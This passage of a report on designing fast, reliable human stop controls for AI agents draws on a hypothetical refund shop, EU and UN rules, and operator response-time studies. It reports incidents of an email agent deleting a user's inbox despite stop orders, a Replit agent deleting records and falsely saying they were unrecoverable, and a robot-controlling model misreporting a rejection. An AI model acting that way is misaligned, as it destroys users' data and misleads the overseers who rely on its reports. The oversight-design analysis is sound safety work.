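She explained how the incident started. Her instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost. Huang criticized the software for not treating the restriction as durable. A permission to read email but not delete it would have stayed in force however much of the conversation the agent lost.

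The lost instruction doesn't explain why three later messages failed. OpenClaw's developers published a partial explanation almost immediately, in the notes for a test version numbered for 24 February. That version added phrases that abort a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of Yue's orders match phrases listed in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Before that version, the software had probably been passing at least two of them to the agent as ordinary conversation.

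A stop order sent as an ordinary message can arrive too late. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that, by default, a message sent during a run reaches the agent only after its current commands have finished. One command in Yue's screenshots included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. If the February version handled messages the same way, an order to stop could have waited until the deletion finished. The screenshots don't show whether this happened or whether the agent received the messages and carried on.

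The longer list of stop phrases helps, but users still have to send them in the conversation, and a phrase works only if it is the whole message. "Stop" aborts the run, but a person in a panic is quite likely to write "Stop deleting my emails", which isn't on the list. For some background processes, the instructions tell users to ask the agent itself to end them, which is of little use if the agent is the problem.

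A separate stop command in OpenClaw avoids some of these difficulties by acting on the whole session. It cancels waiting messages before aborting the active work, because otherwise the end of one task could start the next. The shop's halt control needs to work in the same order if agents have more refunds queued.

The Singapore Consensus states that stop mechanisms should operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent should have no means of tampering with them. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had been using, for example through a second device or an administrator. The shop's halt button should therefore send its command to the payment system without passing through an agent or the chat in which operators give agents instructions. The button also has to be within reach, so operators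 who receive alerts on their phones need one that works from their phones.

### Confirming that the stop took effect

The operator needs the payment system to report whether the payments have stopped, because a button that changes colour when pressed shows only that someone pressed it.

The agent is the wrong source for whether its damage can be undone. Huang describes a Replit coding agent that deleted 1,206 records of executives. When its user asked whether he could get the data back, the agent said he couldn't, although the data was recoverable. A user who trusted that answer might not have tried to restore it.

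Without confirmation, people can also lose interest in intervening. The university tutors remained unsure whether their feedback changed anything, even after the improvements to their screen. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't make up for a missing link between an intervention and its effect. An operator who halts batches for months without learning whether any were fraudulent has much the same problem.

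After a halt, the shop's screen could show "Halt requested, 14:30:05" and then "Payment system confirms 30 refunds held, none sent, 14:30:07". If no confirmation arrived within five seconds, the screen should show that the halt is unconfirmed and offer another route, such as a direct line to the payment company. An operator who pressed the button 60 seconds after the alert would learn this at 65 seconds and have 115 of the median 180 seconds left to try again. The message should also list related activity that the halt didn't cover, such as another agent still issuing store credit to the same thirty accounts.

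## Minimum requirements and what happens when nobody answers

A good screen and a working halt control still need an operator who responds. Several existing rules cover people who have to stop an automated system, but none sets a deadline for the person to act. The EU's AI Act sets no times at all. EU trading rules limit how late an alert can be, and a UN regulation fixes how long an automated car must wait for its driver.

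### The EU AI Act

Under the current text of Article 14 of the Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

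The article sets no time limit for any of this. It requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A stop that regularly came after the harm would be hard to call effective oversight, but the provider has to work out the acceptable delay alone.

Article 14's only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum. Where it applies, slow responses delay any action on the match.

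Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act and pushed back the dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The Annex III categories that Besanson lists don't include refunds, so Article 14 probably won't bind the refund shop even then.

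### Five seconds for a trading alert

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm's monitoring systems to produce real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The five seconds start at the event, so the limit covers detection as well as delivery. The refund shop's monitor checks every two minutes, so it would not meet this requirement.

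The rules don't set a specific time for staff to respond to an alert. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must be able to take remedial action "as soon as possible". The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue, but this doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through. At Knight Capital, unwanted positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds, so an alert that met the time limit for alerts would still have arrived after considerable damage.

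RTS 6 therefore also requires controls that work without anyone watching. Limits on price, size and the number of messages block bad orders in advance. A separate throttle counts how often a strategy has run and, after a preset number of repetitions, disables the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a counter, running outside Knight's faulty program, might have ended that episode early.

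The same regulation allows much more time for alerts about possible market manipulation. They can wait until the start of the next trading day because they are used to investigate trades that have already happened.

These rules apply whether or not a trading algorithm uses AI. AI-based trading is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, a law firm's summary of non-binding guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. Article 14 therefore doesn't cover the trading systems subject to the five-second limit, and it sets no equivalent limit for the high-risk systems it does cover.

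### Ten seconds for a driver

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute says the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over, before it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre. A draft Indian standard from ARAI, a vehicle research association, defines this manoeuvre as a procedure to minimise risks in traffic. The car performs it automatically if the driver doesn't respond, or after a severe failure.

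Only about one driver in 600 would need more than ten seconds to take over, given the typical takeover times and spread reported earlier. But in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, where nothing was urgent, the slowest driver took 25.7 seconds. If a driver takes too long, the car can bring itself to a stop, according to the copy of the regulation on MarkLines. Without this fallback, a ten-second wait would be much more dangerous, especially at high speed. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2025) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, at which a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

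The regulation also shortens the driver's response time by requiring screens that the driver was using for something else to go blank as soon as the request appears. The shop could do the same by covering the window in which an operator is writing up another case.

Under the Indian draft, the car prompts the driver when there is time for a response, but performs an emergency manoeuvre by itself when there is an imminent collision risk. The draft defines a collision risk as imminent if the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. This division is sensible for AI agents too.

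Regulation 157 may soon matter less. In July 2026 the UN received a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, and countries have six months before it counts as adopted (United Nations, 2026). A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt cars from Regulation 157 if their lane keeping is already approved under the new regulation.

### Proposals for new minimums

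*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a July 2026 preprint, sets out what an interface for intervening in an automated process should offer. People should be able to observe selected parts of the process, see what they could do, and start, complete, end and sometimes revise an intervention "easily, quickly, and robustly". The paper doesn't put a number on "quickly". It also says that intervention should be exceptional, and that if people have to correct a system repeatedly, its owner should reconfigure or replace it.

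In the paper, every intervention is temporary. The automation takes over again after a set time or a particular event, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. This suits the paper's example of a driver who pauses automatic parking while a group of small children walks past. A timed halt would be dangerous in the refund shop, because if it expired after ten minutes, the system would pay out thirty fraudulent refunds. The shop's halt should end only when a person releases the batch, much as a disabled trading system stays off until someone re-enables it.

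*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group ARI, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. US policy currently calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons but doesn't define the phrase.

The lower end of ARI's evidence comes from studies of drivers taking over automated cars, which suggest that people need at least three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and that their awareness keeps improving until about seven. For the upper end, ARI cites combat research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made identification significantly worse. Commanders could waive the five-second requirement. The proposal also excludes defences against incoming rockets and shells, because some of them have to fire within milliseconds.

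ARI concedes the main military objection, that an opponent without the five-second delay could act faster. It replies that the delay is a small disadvantage and that existing systems already keep short supervisory windows. But it puts the windows of two of them, Aegis and Patriot, at only a few seconds. If that is right, some of their engagements would need a waiver or an exclusion.

There is also little evidence for five seconds in particular. Drivers can see the road, while a weapons operator may have to judge whether a radio signal really comes from the ship in a satellite image. The combat research is about late position data rather than time to think, so it offers little evidence of how long a pause can safely last. ARI's own example, from the invasion of Iraq, is also discouraging. A Patriot crew shot down an allied Tornado jet after its operator had less than ten seconds to assess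 the target, and ARI accepts that this doesn't show five seconds would have prevented the mistake.

An inspector can check a fixed minimum in a log, and commanders remain free to require more time. But operators can spend the five seconds just waiting for a button to become active, and in slower work the minimum makes almost no difference. With the shop's median response of 60 seconds and a σR of 0.8, only one response in 1,000 takes less than five seconds.

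A minimum based on the task would be more useful. If the shop wants 95 percent of responses to finish in time, it needs about 224 seconds, before allowing for queues and non-responses. Roughly two thirds of its bad batches leave less time than that, so the shop can't rely on the operator alone for those.

### What the system does by itself

A fail-safe default takes over when no operator answers an alert in time. The system can hold the action until someone responds, deny it, or continue more slowly. The safest option depends on the action, but the designer has to choose it in advance because no operator will be there to decide when the default is needed.

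In Besanson's example, an agent buys goods for a company. When the agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more, a program suspends the order before it reaches the purchasing system and sends it to the procurement managers. They have 600 seconds to approve, deny or change it. The program checks a changed order again, so a manager can't accidentally make it break another rule.

If the managers deny the order, the agent makes a new plan. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system treats the order as denied and, in Besanson's algorithm, ends the whole run. This stops the agent from retrying until a manager is too busy to object. The check applies to the value of each order separately, so two orders of €30,000 would both pass. The company would also need a limit on total spending.

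Besanson presents this as a way to put Article 14 into practice, but the company, not the law, sets the €50,000 and the 600 seconds after taking legal advice.

Ten minutes may still be too short if the managers are busy. Suppose two managers receive 20 requests an hour, and each request takes four minutes on average. In the queue model used earlier, about 10 percent of requests would wait more than ten minutes before anyone looked at them. At 27 requests an hour, about half would. These figures are somewhat too high, because orders denied by timeout would leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. The company should still count its timeouts. If they cause most denials, it has too few managers or too low a threshold.

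If unanswered actions proceed, more of them go unchecked as operators get busier, and none are checked when everyone is away. Besanson therefore requires the system to deny an action whenever no operator can answer within the reversibility window.

For the refund shop, holding flagged refunds is better than denying them. Most alerts are false, and a late refund inconveniences an honest customer less than having to apply again. The payment system would hold every flagged batch until an operator releases it.

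Without the hold, the shop stops about 75 percent of the bad batches that its monitor flags, even with an operator who is always free. With the hold, slow responses and non-responses no longer lose money, so it stops 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent are batches that an operator looks at and wrongly releases. The hold can't prevent those releases or stop bad batches that the monitor misses.

Holding flagged batches until an operator answers would delay few payouts. The shop gets 20 alerts an hour from about 365 batches. With three operators, and if harmless batches take as long to assess as bad ones, about five flagged batches an hour would still be unanswered when they were due to pay out. Nearly all of those would come from honest customers, who would wait longer. But operators who can see customers waiting may feel pressure to release batches without reading them, so the shop should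 keep checking a sample of released batches.

The default also has to cover a broken monitor, which produces no alerts and can look exactly like a quiet day. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes an experiment in which one safety rule required a robot to stop whenever its camera disconnected. When the researchers tried this once on a real humanoid robot, the robot did not move, as intended. The shop's payment system could similarly hold all new refunds whenever the monitor misses a check.

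### Can a language model act as the emergency brake?

If people are too slow, a designer might ask another AI model to decide when to stop. Bajrami and colleagues' main experiment tested whether language models that control a humanoid robot follow simple safety rules, such as slowing down when a person is within one metre and stopping when the person is within half a metre. After a camera failure, the robot had 500 milliseconds to stop moving. Four models each completed ten sessions of 100 text commands with invented sensor readings, five with the full conversation history and five with a shortened one.

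The table shows results for the five sessions with the full history.

| Model | Median time per command | Rule violations in 500 commands |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3:8b, on a local computer | 1.26 seconds | 156 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 seconds | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 seconds | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 seconds | 0 |

Every model was too slow for the half-second limit, and the fastest one broke the rules most often. Four models are too few to show that speed causes violations. The times cover the whole response, including the sensor checks, so a stop command could have come somewhat earlier. These were small models, well behind the best available by late 2026, and newer ones may do better on both measures. But a certified protective stop reacts within milliseconds, and a model that must first read a conversation is unlikely to match that.

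Delay could also grow during a session. In an early run of Claude Haiku without stored prompts, the median delay was 48.3 seconds overall, but it rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late. A designer who timed only the first few commands would have greatly underestimated the delay.

Some failures were unrelated to response time. GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected a command while the robot was moving at 50 percent of its maximum speed with a person 0.6 metres away. The limit was 30 percent. In an early test, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its answer, which left the robot unresponsive. The researchers then capped each turn at 20 calls, and later runs reached the cap on 21 turns.

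Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple, predictable monitors should handle time-critical stops and that language models should make only decisions that can wait for a conversational turn. Besanson similarly objects to safety checks that call a second language model, because they add delay to every step and can be as unpredictable as the agent they are supposed to restrain.

In the refund shop, a model that took five seconds would be fast enough, so reliability is a better reason than speed to keep it out of the default response. Ordinary software can apply the rule "Hold every flagged batch until an operator releases it" every time. A model could still help by gathering the evidence that the operator reads.

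### When stopping does harm

Holding a refund is a mild measure, but some systems are dangerous to stop halfway, such as a car changing lanes. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (Zu, Cai and Li, 2026) describes a system whose response to a new hazard depends on how far the car has moved. Until the car's centre reaches the line between the lanes, the system can return it to its original lane if the way back is clear. After that, the system no longer turns back automatically, because doing so may cause a collision with a car behind.

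The system looks for the least risky way forward, first by trying to slow down in the new lane. If that is no longer possible, it performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, and it asks the driver to take over if the automation can't continue safely. In simulations, it gave 1.84 seconds of warning before a conflict, compared with 0.86 for a simpler method. Both are shorter than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so a driver who got the request at that point would often be too late. The paper's logic is more useful than its numbers, because the published version still has blank placeholders in a table of its risk model's accuracy.

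Similarly, a financial firm that abruptly switches off an algorithm may be left holding shares that the algorithm was about to sell. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing their open orders and positions. The AI Act also refers to stopping "in a safe state", but leaves the designer to decide what that state is.

Denying a request when nobody answers can also cause harm. If Besanson's purchasing agent worked for a hospital, a denied order could leave patients without medicine. A better default might be to buy two days' supply and hold the rest of the order, which limits the loss from a mistaken order without letting the hospital run out. For an agent that defends a network against an attack, the safest default may be to let it keep blocking suspicious traffic but prevent it from deleting anything.

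A designer should write down the safe state for each type of action at three points: before it starts, while it is under way, and after it can no longer be undone. If every automatic response is dangerous and people can't answer in time, the agent shouldn't have that task.

Stopping and restarting repeatedly can also be harmful. Zu and colleagues use one risk level to abort a lane change and a lower one to resume it, so that a small fluctuation doesn't send the car back and forth. The shop can also use two thresholds when alerts surge. For example, it could pause its agents when five alerts are waiting and allow a restart only when no more than one is left.

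### Minimum requirements for the refund shop

The table assumes 20 alerts an hour, three operators and at least 150 seconds between approval and payout. None of the rules above binds the shop, so "rule" marks a requirement borrowed from one of them. "Evidence" marks a requirement based on measurements or calculations, including the shop's invented records, and "judgement" marks a choice another designer could reasonably make differently.

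The first requirement matters most because it stops a slow operator from costing the shop money. With it in place, the targets for staffing and response time mainly protect honest customers from long waits. The monitor can also keep its two-minute interval, despite failing the trading standard, because the hold still takes effect before the earliest payout. Staged alerts are harmless tests that operators can't tell apart from real alerts.

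| Requirement | Delay it cuts | Target | Pass test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold flagged batches until an operator releases them | Slow response and non-response | No flagged batch pays out without a release | Leave staged alerts unanswered overnight and check that no money leaves | Judgement, modelled on SARC |
| Check refunds before they can pay out | Detection | Hold in place within 125 seconds of approval | Plant a bad batch just after a check | Evidence: payout records |
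| Hold all new refunds if the monitor fails | Detection that never comes | Within 10 seconds of a missed check | Switch the monitor off without warning | Judgement, modelled on the robot's camera rule |
| Deliver alerts promptly | Delivery | On screen within 5 seconds of the monitor's finding | Compare the monitor's log with the screen's | Rule: RTS 6, though its clock starts at the event |
| Add a sound and assign each alert to one operator | Noticing | No reaction to at most 2 percent of alerts | Send staged alerts on every shift | Evidence for the sound, judgement for the rest |
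| Show the evidence and the deadline | Understanding and deciding | 95 percent of responses within 180 seconds | Time staged batches and count wrong decisions | Evidence: response log |
| Have enough operators | Waiting in the queue | At most 5 percent of alerts wait over 3 minutes | Check the log for the busiest hours | Evidence for the staffing, judgement for the limit |
| Send halts straight to the payment system | Lag after the operator acts | Confirmation within 5 seconds | Halt a staged batch while agents are busy and check the payment record | Rule for a stop control: Article 14 and RTS 6. Judgement for the time |
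| Pause the agents when alerts pile up | Growth of the queue | No new approvals once 5 alerts are waiting, and a named person restarts them when at most 1 is left | Send 20 staged alerts at once | Rule for an automatic cut-off: RTS 6. Judgement for the numbers |
| Call a second person | Non-response | Within 10 minutes of an unanswered alert | Ask the operator to ignore a staged alert | Judgement |
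| Define a safe state for every type of action | Hesitation over whether to stop | All action types covered before launch | Interrupt each type before, during and after it takes effect | Rule: Article 14 |

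## Testing the estimates with real operators

An operator who halts one staged batch in time has shown that a timely halt is possible, but the next one may still be late. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to what nuclear plant staff do by hand during a fire, calls an action feasible if people can complete it within the time available. It calls the action reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. Most of the refund shop's figures so far are predictions that only a test with real operators can check.

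*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors might check human oversight. They can use a checklist to confirm that an AI system has a stop button and that its overseers have been trained, or they can watch overseers at work and count how often they catch and override bad output. Watching overseers costs more and requires people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using such tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. Oversight that depends on speed is such a case, because checking for a stop button doesn't measure how quickly people press it.

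### How well the models fit real timings

The HCR model, an older model related to the HCR/ORE formula, predicts how long control-room crews take to respond. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (Dolby, 1990) compares its predictions with operators' times on a full-scale nuclear simulator. The timings agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results depended heavily on how the analyst classified the operators' behaviour, for example as following a rule or as reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. Dolby also questioned the methods for estimating the median response time, especially when analysts apply simulator timings to a real plant.

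An error in the median can matter a lot, since a median of 90 seconds instead of 60 would nearly double the shop's late halts.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025) tested 13 distributions at Idaho National Laboratory, using the times that student and professional operators took to do single steps during a simulated accident. The table shows whether a lognormal distribution fitted the times from one of the two simulators. "Fits" means only that the data gave no strong reason to reject the lognormal.

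| Type of step | 20 students | 20 professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Operate a control | Fits (59 timings) | Fits (57 timings) |
| Look for information | Rejected (80) | Rejected (78) |
| Obtain information | Rejected (49) | Rejected (49) |
| Set a value | Fits (10) | Rejected (10) |
| Make a decision from a procedure | Fits (50) | Rejected (48) |

Sample size explains some of this pattern. On the other simulator, 12 of the 13 distributions fitted the times for obtaining information, but there were only six timings from students and ten from professionals, too few to rule out many distributions. None of the 13 fitted the times for looking for information in the table, where each group supplied about 80 timings.

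These results don't rule out a lognormal for the shop. The steps were short (students took about 12 seconds on average to operate a control), and a whole response might follow a smoother curve than its parts. With enough data, a test will also reject a curve that is good enough for practical use. A more useful check is whether the curve predicts the right share of responses by the deadlines that matter, such as 90, 180 and 360 seconds.

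### Simulators and real events

Nuclear plants offer a rare comparison between simulated and real emergencies. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft NRC report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, compares how long crews took in each to isolate a steam generator after one of its tubes burst.

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
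| Six real events with large leaks | 18.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Simulator, 23 Korean crews | 19.8 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Simulator, three US crews | 19.0 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Simulator, 14 crews, digital control room | 15.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Simulator, six Korean crews at another type of plant | 13.8 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The means are fairly close, but the real events varied more. Differences between plants may explain part of this, since the six events happened at six plants over 15 years. Even so, a designer who relies on the spread from a simulator could underestimate how often operators respond late.

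All the simulated accidents in the table were straightforward. When researchers gave the 14 crews a harder version, in which a broken steam pipe hid the usual signs, the mean rose to 26.9 minutes and the standard deviation to 6.4. Two real events with small leaks, which disturbed the plant less, took 40 and 58 minutes. The shop would also underestimate response times if it tested only with obvious fraud.

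The report also shows how leaving out a slow response can make people look faster. In a harder version of the US test, the four recorded times were 11.2, 24.5, 33.0 and 94.5 minutes. Xing and colleagues excluded the longest, which lowered the mean from 40.8 minutes to 22.9, because the NRC's method counts failures of thinking separately from slowness. A designer who drops such a case from the timings must still count it as a failure.

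Crews in another study took 13.8 minutes to finish, according to the original records. They had seemed to take 5.5 minutes because the study counted only the time spent on each of eight tasks and not the time between them. The shop would make the same mistake if it added up the seconds that operators spend on each screen.

The review by Liang and colleagues found faster takeovers on real roads, which suggests that simulators can also overestimate response times. So there is no standard correction for simulator results, and each kind of work needs its own comparison with real conditions.

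### What a shorter deadline does

*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) presents a standard simulator test for comparing takeover displays. Drivers let the car drive itself at 100 km/h while they search a screen for the largest circle. After about 45 seconds, the car issues a takeover request and an obstacle appears 221 metres ahead, eight seconds away. The obstacle isn't visible before the request, so drivers can't prepare by glancing up early. They go through 12 such scenes in about 15 minutes. Four of the scenes need no lane change, so drivers don't learn to swerve at every request.

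In one trial, 20 drivers had the full eight seconds to take over. A warning light in the wing mirror helped them take over faster when another car was approaching from behind, but it didn't improve how well they did it. In another trial with 20 drivers, the researchers cut the time to 5.5 seconds. Drivers reacted faster and more forcefully, but they may not have had time to understand the situation. The researchers chose eight seconds for the final test because they wanted to measure decisions as well as reflexes.

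Response times measured under one deadline may therefore be wrong for another. If the shop tested every batch with ten minutes left, its operators would probably look slower and more careful than they are with 90 seconds left.

Schömig and colleagues recommend ten drivers per display as a practical minimum, though they say a proper calculation usually calls for more. They designed the test to compare displays during development, not to approve a finished system. Ten drivers may be enough to find a large difference in average speed, but are too few to show that late responses are rare.

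### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have timed people from an alert about an AI agent to a confirmed stop. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, calls human approval of agents' actions "one of the least measured" protections.

The closest match may be *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), in which people supervised a robot while doing a second task. Software that learned when to ask for help sent fewer alerts than a fixed threshold did, and overall performance improved. Recovery times were shorter, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were helping a stuck robot rather than stopping one that was doing harm.

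*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports how long people's interventions lasted, not how soon they began after an alert. People who worked with a web agent spent an average of 23.9 seconds intervening on standard tasks and 13.8 seconds on tasks they chose freely. Tang and colleagues used recordings of an agent, so pausing could not prevent any of its actions.

### A study for the refund shop

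The shop could fill this gap for its own operators in seven steps.

1. **Build a copy of the shop.** The copy replays recorded refunds and moves no real money. The team switches off the hold on flagged batches in the copy, so a late halt ends in a simulated payout.
2. **Recruit people who do this work.** The shop is too small to supply them all, so some come from similar companies. Twenty-four operators form eight crews of three, and each crew works four full shifts, including nights.
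3. **Give them their ordinary work.** They write up cases and answer customers between alerts, and the team measures that work too, so nobody can neglect it to watch the alert screen.
4. **Keep alerts as they are in real life.** The crew gets 20 alerts an hour. In an eight-hour shift, about 15 of the 160 alerts concern bad batches, or five for each operator. Operators know that the study includes fraud, but not how much or when.
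5. **Fix the right answers in advance.** The harmless batches include convincing lookalikes, such as thirty refunds to one address that turns out to be a student hall.
6. **Vary the deadline.** A quarter of the bad batches pay out 90 seconds after the alert, half after 180 and a quarter after 360.
7. **Compare two screens.** One is the shop's current screen, and the other shows the evidence and a countdown. Each crew works two shifts with each. Half the crews start with the new screen, and every case appears on both screens, but to different crews.

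The fifth step matters because people disagree about when an agent should be stopped. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people applied the same rules to the same record of an agent's work and barely agreed on where someone should have stepped in. If the shop decided afterwards which halts were right, it could explain away almost any result.

The study would produce 480 alerts about bad batches, or 240 with each screen. If the new screen raised the share of bad batches stopped from 75 to 85 percent, a study of this size would detect the improvement about four times in five. It would probably miss a gain of two or three points.

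Every computer involved has to use the same clock and record these moments:

| Moment | Where the time comes from | What the gap since the previous moment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approves the bad batch | Payment system | Starting point |
| Monitor flags it | Monitor's log | Detection |
| Alert appears | Operator's screen | Delivery |
| Operator opens the batch | Operator's screen | Waiting and noticing |
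| Operator presses "Halt batch" | Operator's screen | Understanding and deciding |
| Payment system holds the money | Payment system | Lag before the halt takes effect |

The team also has to log what the operator was doing when the alert appeared. Otherwise it can't tell an alert that waited in a queue from one that a free operator overlooked.

A stop counts only if it meets the condition in the last row. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examines the approval gates, cancellations and time limits in software for building AI agents. Someone who clicks "reject" on a payment assumes that it hasn't gone through. If it has, the rejection changes nothing, but a study that timed only the click would still record a success.

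The main result is the share of bad batches that the payment system held before the payout. The study also has to count harmless batches that operators halted, or a crew that halted everything would get a perfect score. Operators' confidence is no substitute for these measurements, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with programmers.

### Alerts that nobody answers

Some alerts will have no response time because nobody responded before the recording stopped. A *survival curve*, which shows the share of alerts still unanswered after a given time, can include these censored alerts without guessing when a response would have come. At each response, the analyst multiplies the previous share by the fraction of pending alerts that remain unanswered.

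Suppose the shop tests ten alerts and watches each for up to 15 minutes.

| Seconds after the alert | Alerts still waiting | What happens | Share unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | One answer | 90 percent |
| 50 | 9 | One answer | 80 percent |
| 60 | 8 | One answer | 70 percent |
| 80 | 7 | One answer | 60 percent |
| 90 | 6 | One recording fails | 60 percent |
| 120 | 5 | One answer | 48 percent |
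| 150 | 4 | One answer | 36 percent |
| 200 | 3 | One answer | 24 percent |
| 900 | 2 | The test ends with no further answers | 24 percent |

The failed recording doesn't lower the curve, but it leaves fewer alerts waiting, so each later answer lowers the curve by more. After 180 seconds, 36 percent of alerts have no answer. Discarding the three alerts without a response time would have reduced this figure to 14 percent (one late answer in seven), and counting the failed recording as a missing answer would have raised it to 40 percent.

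The curve stays flat after 200 seconds, which suggests that the remaining 24 percent are mostly non-responses rather than slow answers. With only ten alerts, this estimate is very rough. In a larger test, the shop could use the height of the flat part as a starting value for *q*, its chance of non-response, and fit a lognormal to the rest.

The method works only if recordings end for reasons unrelated to the operator's speed, as is usually the case with a computer crash. When a payout removes the alert from the screen, the recording's end may be related to speed, because operators may respond differently to urgent batches. Alerts should therefore stay open for the full 15 minutes.

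If an operator wrongly releases a bad batch, the analyst should keep the batch in the total and count it as never halted. Marking the alert as censored would treat a halt as still possible, although the operator has already closed the case.

### How many alerts a test needs

Late responses are hard to rule out because a short test can easily miss them. Suppose operators respond in time to exactly 99 percent of alerts. The chance that they answer 100 in a row on time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so a perfect score on 100 alerts is weak evidence that they do better than that. The chance falls below 5 percent only at 299 alerts:

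0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

If 299 independent responses are all on time, the shop can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of responses will be on time. It would need 2,995 responses, all on time, to support 99.9 percent. A test that allows some late responses needs more responses in total.

| Share on time to support, at 95 percent confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
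|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 59 alerts | 93 | 124 |
| 98 percent | 149 alerts | 236 | 313 |
| 99 percent | 299 alerts | 473 | 628 |

A curve fitted to the response times can estimate, with fewer alerts, how often rare late responses occur, but the estimate then depends on the shape of the curve's tail, where there are hardly any data.

A good system can also fail a strict test. If the shop's operators were on time for 99.5 percent of alerts, the chance of at least one late response in 299 alerts would still be more than three in four. The team can't solve this by restarting the count after each failure, because even a poor system would eventually produce a long enough run of on-time responses.

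The figures are valid only if each response is independent of the others. When one person answers many alerts, the responses are not independent, because an operator who is slow once is likely to be slow again. A common adjustment divides the number of alerts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of alerts each person answers and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With an *r* of only 0.05, 300 alerts split evenly among three operators give about as much information as 50 independent ones. Splitting them among 30 operators raises that to about 207.

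Adding operators is therefore more useful than adding alerts for each operator. To calculate the margin of error, the team can resample operators, keeping each operator's alerts together, instead of resampling individual alerts. It should also plot the results in chronological order, because if operators improve during the study, the average will overstate how well a new operator would perform.

### Comparing the prediction with new data

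A formula will look good on the data the designer used to fit it. The shop should therefore use some crews to estimate the median and spread of response times and the rate of non-response, write down its predictions, and test them on other crews with cases nobody has seen.

The comparison should cover each deadline separately, because errors at short and long deadlines can cancel out. Suppose the new crews answer 160 bad-batch alerts while they are free, and the shop predicts lateness using a median response time of 60 seconds and a σR of 0.8. The results below are invented.

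| Time available | Alerts | Late halts predicted | Late halts in the test | Predicted with 5 percent non-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 40 | 12.2 | 13 | 13.6 |
| 180 seconds | 80 | 6.8 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 360 seconds | 40 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The original prediction is close at 90 seconds but much too low at 360. This pattern suggests that some alerts got no response at all, because if operators were slower in general, lateness would have risen most at the short deadline. The last column fits better, but the shop would have chosen the 5 percent after seeing these results, so it needs to test the corrected formula on new data before relying on it.

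The team has to set its pass criteria before the first shift. The criteria should state the share of alerts that operators must handle in time, the confidence required, which alerts count, and what the shop will do if the system fails. They should also list the few reasons for excluding an alert, which can include a power cut but not an unusually slow response.

The criteria also have to leave some margin. The shop wants 95 percent of responses within 180 seconds and has recorded almost exactly that rate. A system that only just meets this target would pass the 59-alert test one time in 20, while a system with a true rate of 99 percent would pass it 55 percent of the time. The 99 percent system would pass the 124-alert test, which allows two failures, 87 percent of the time, and this longer test is no easier for a bad system to pass.

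### Drills in live use

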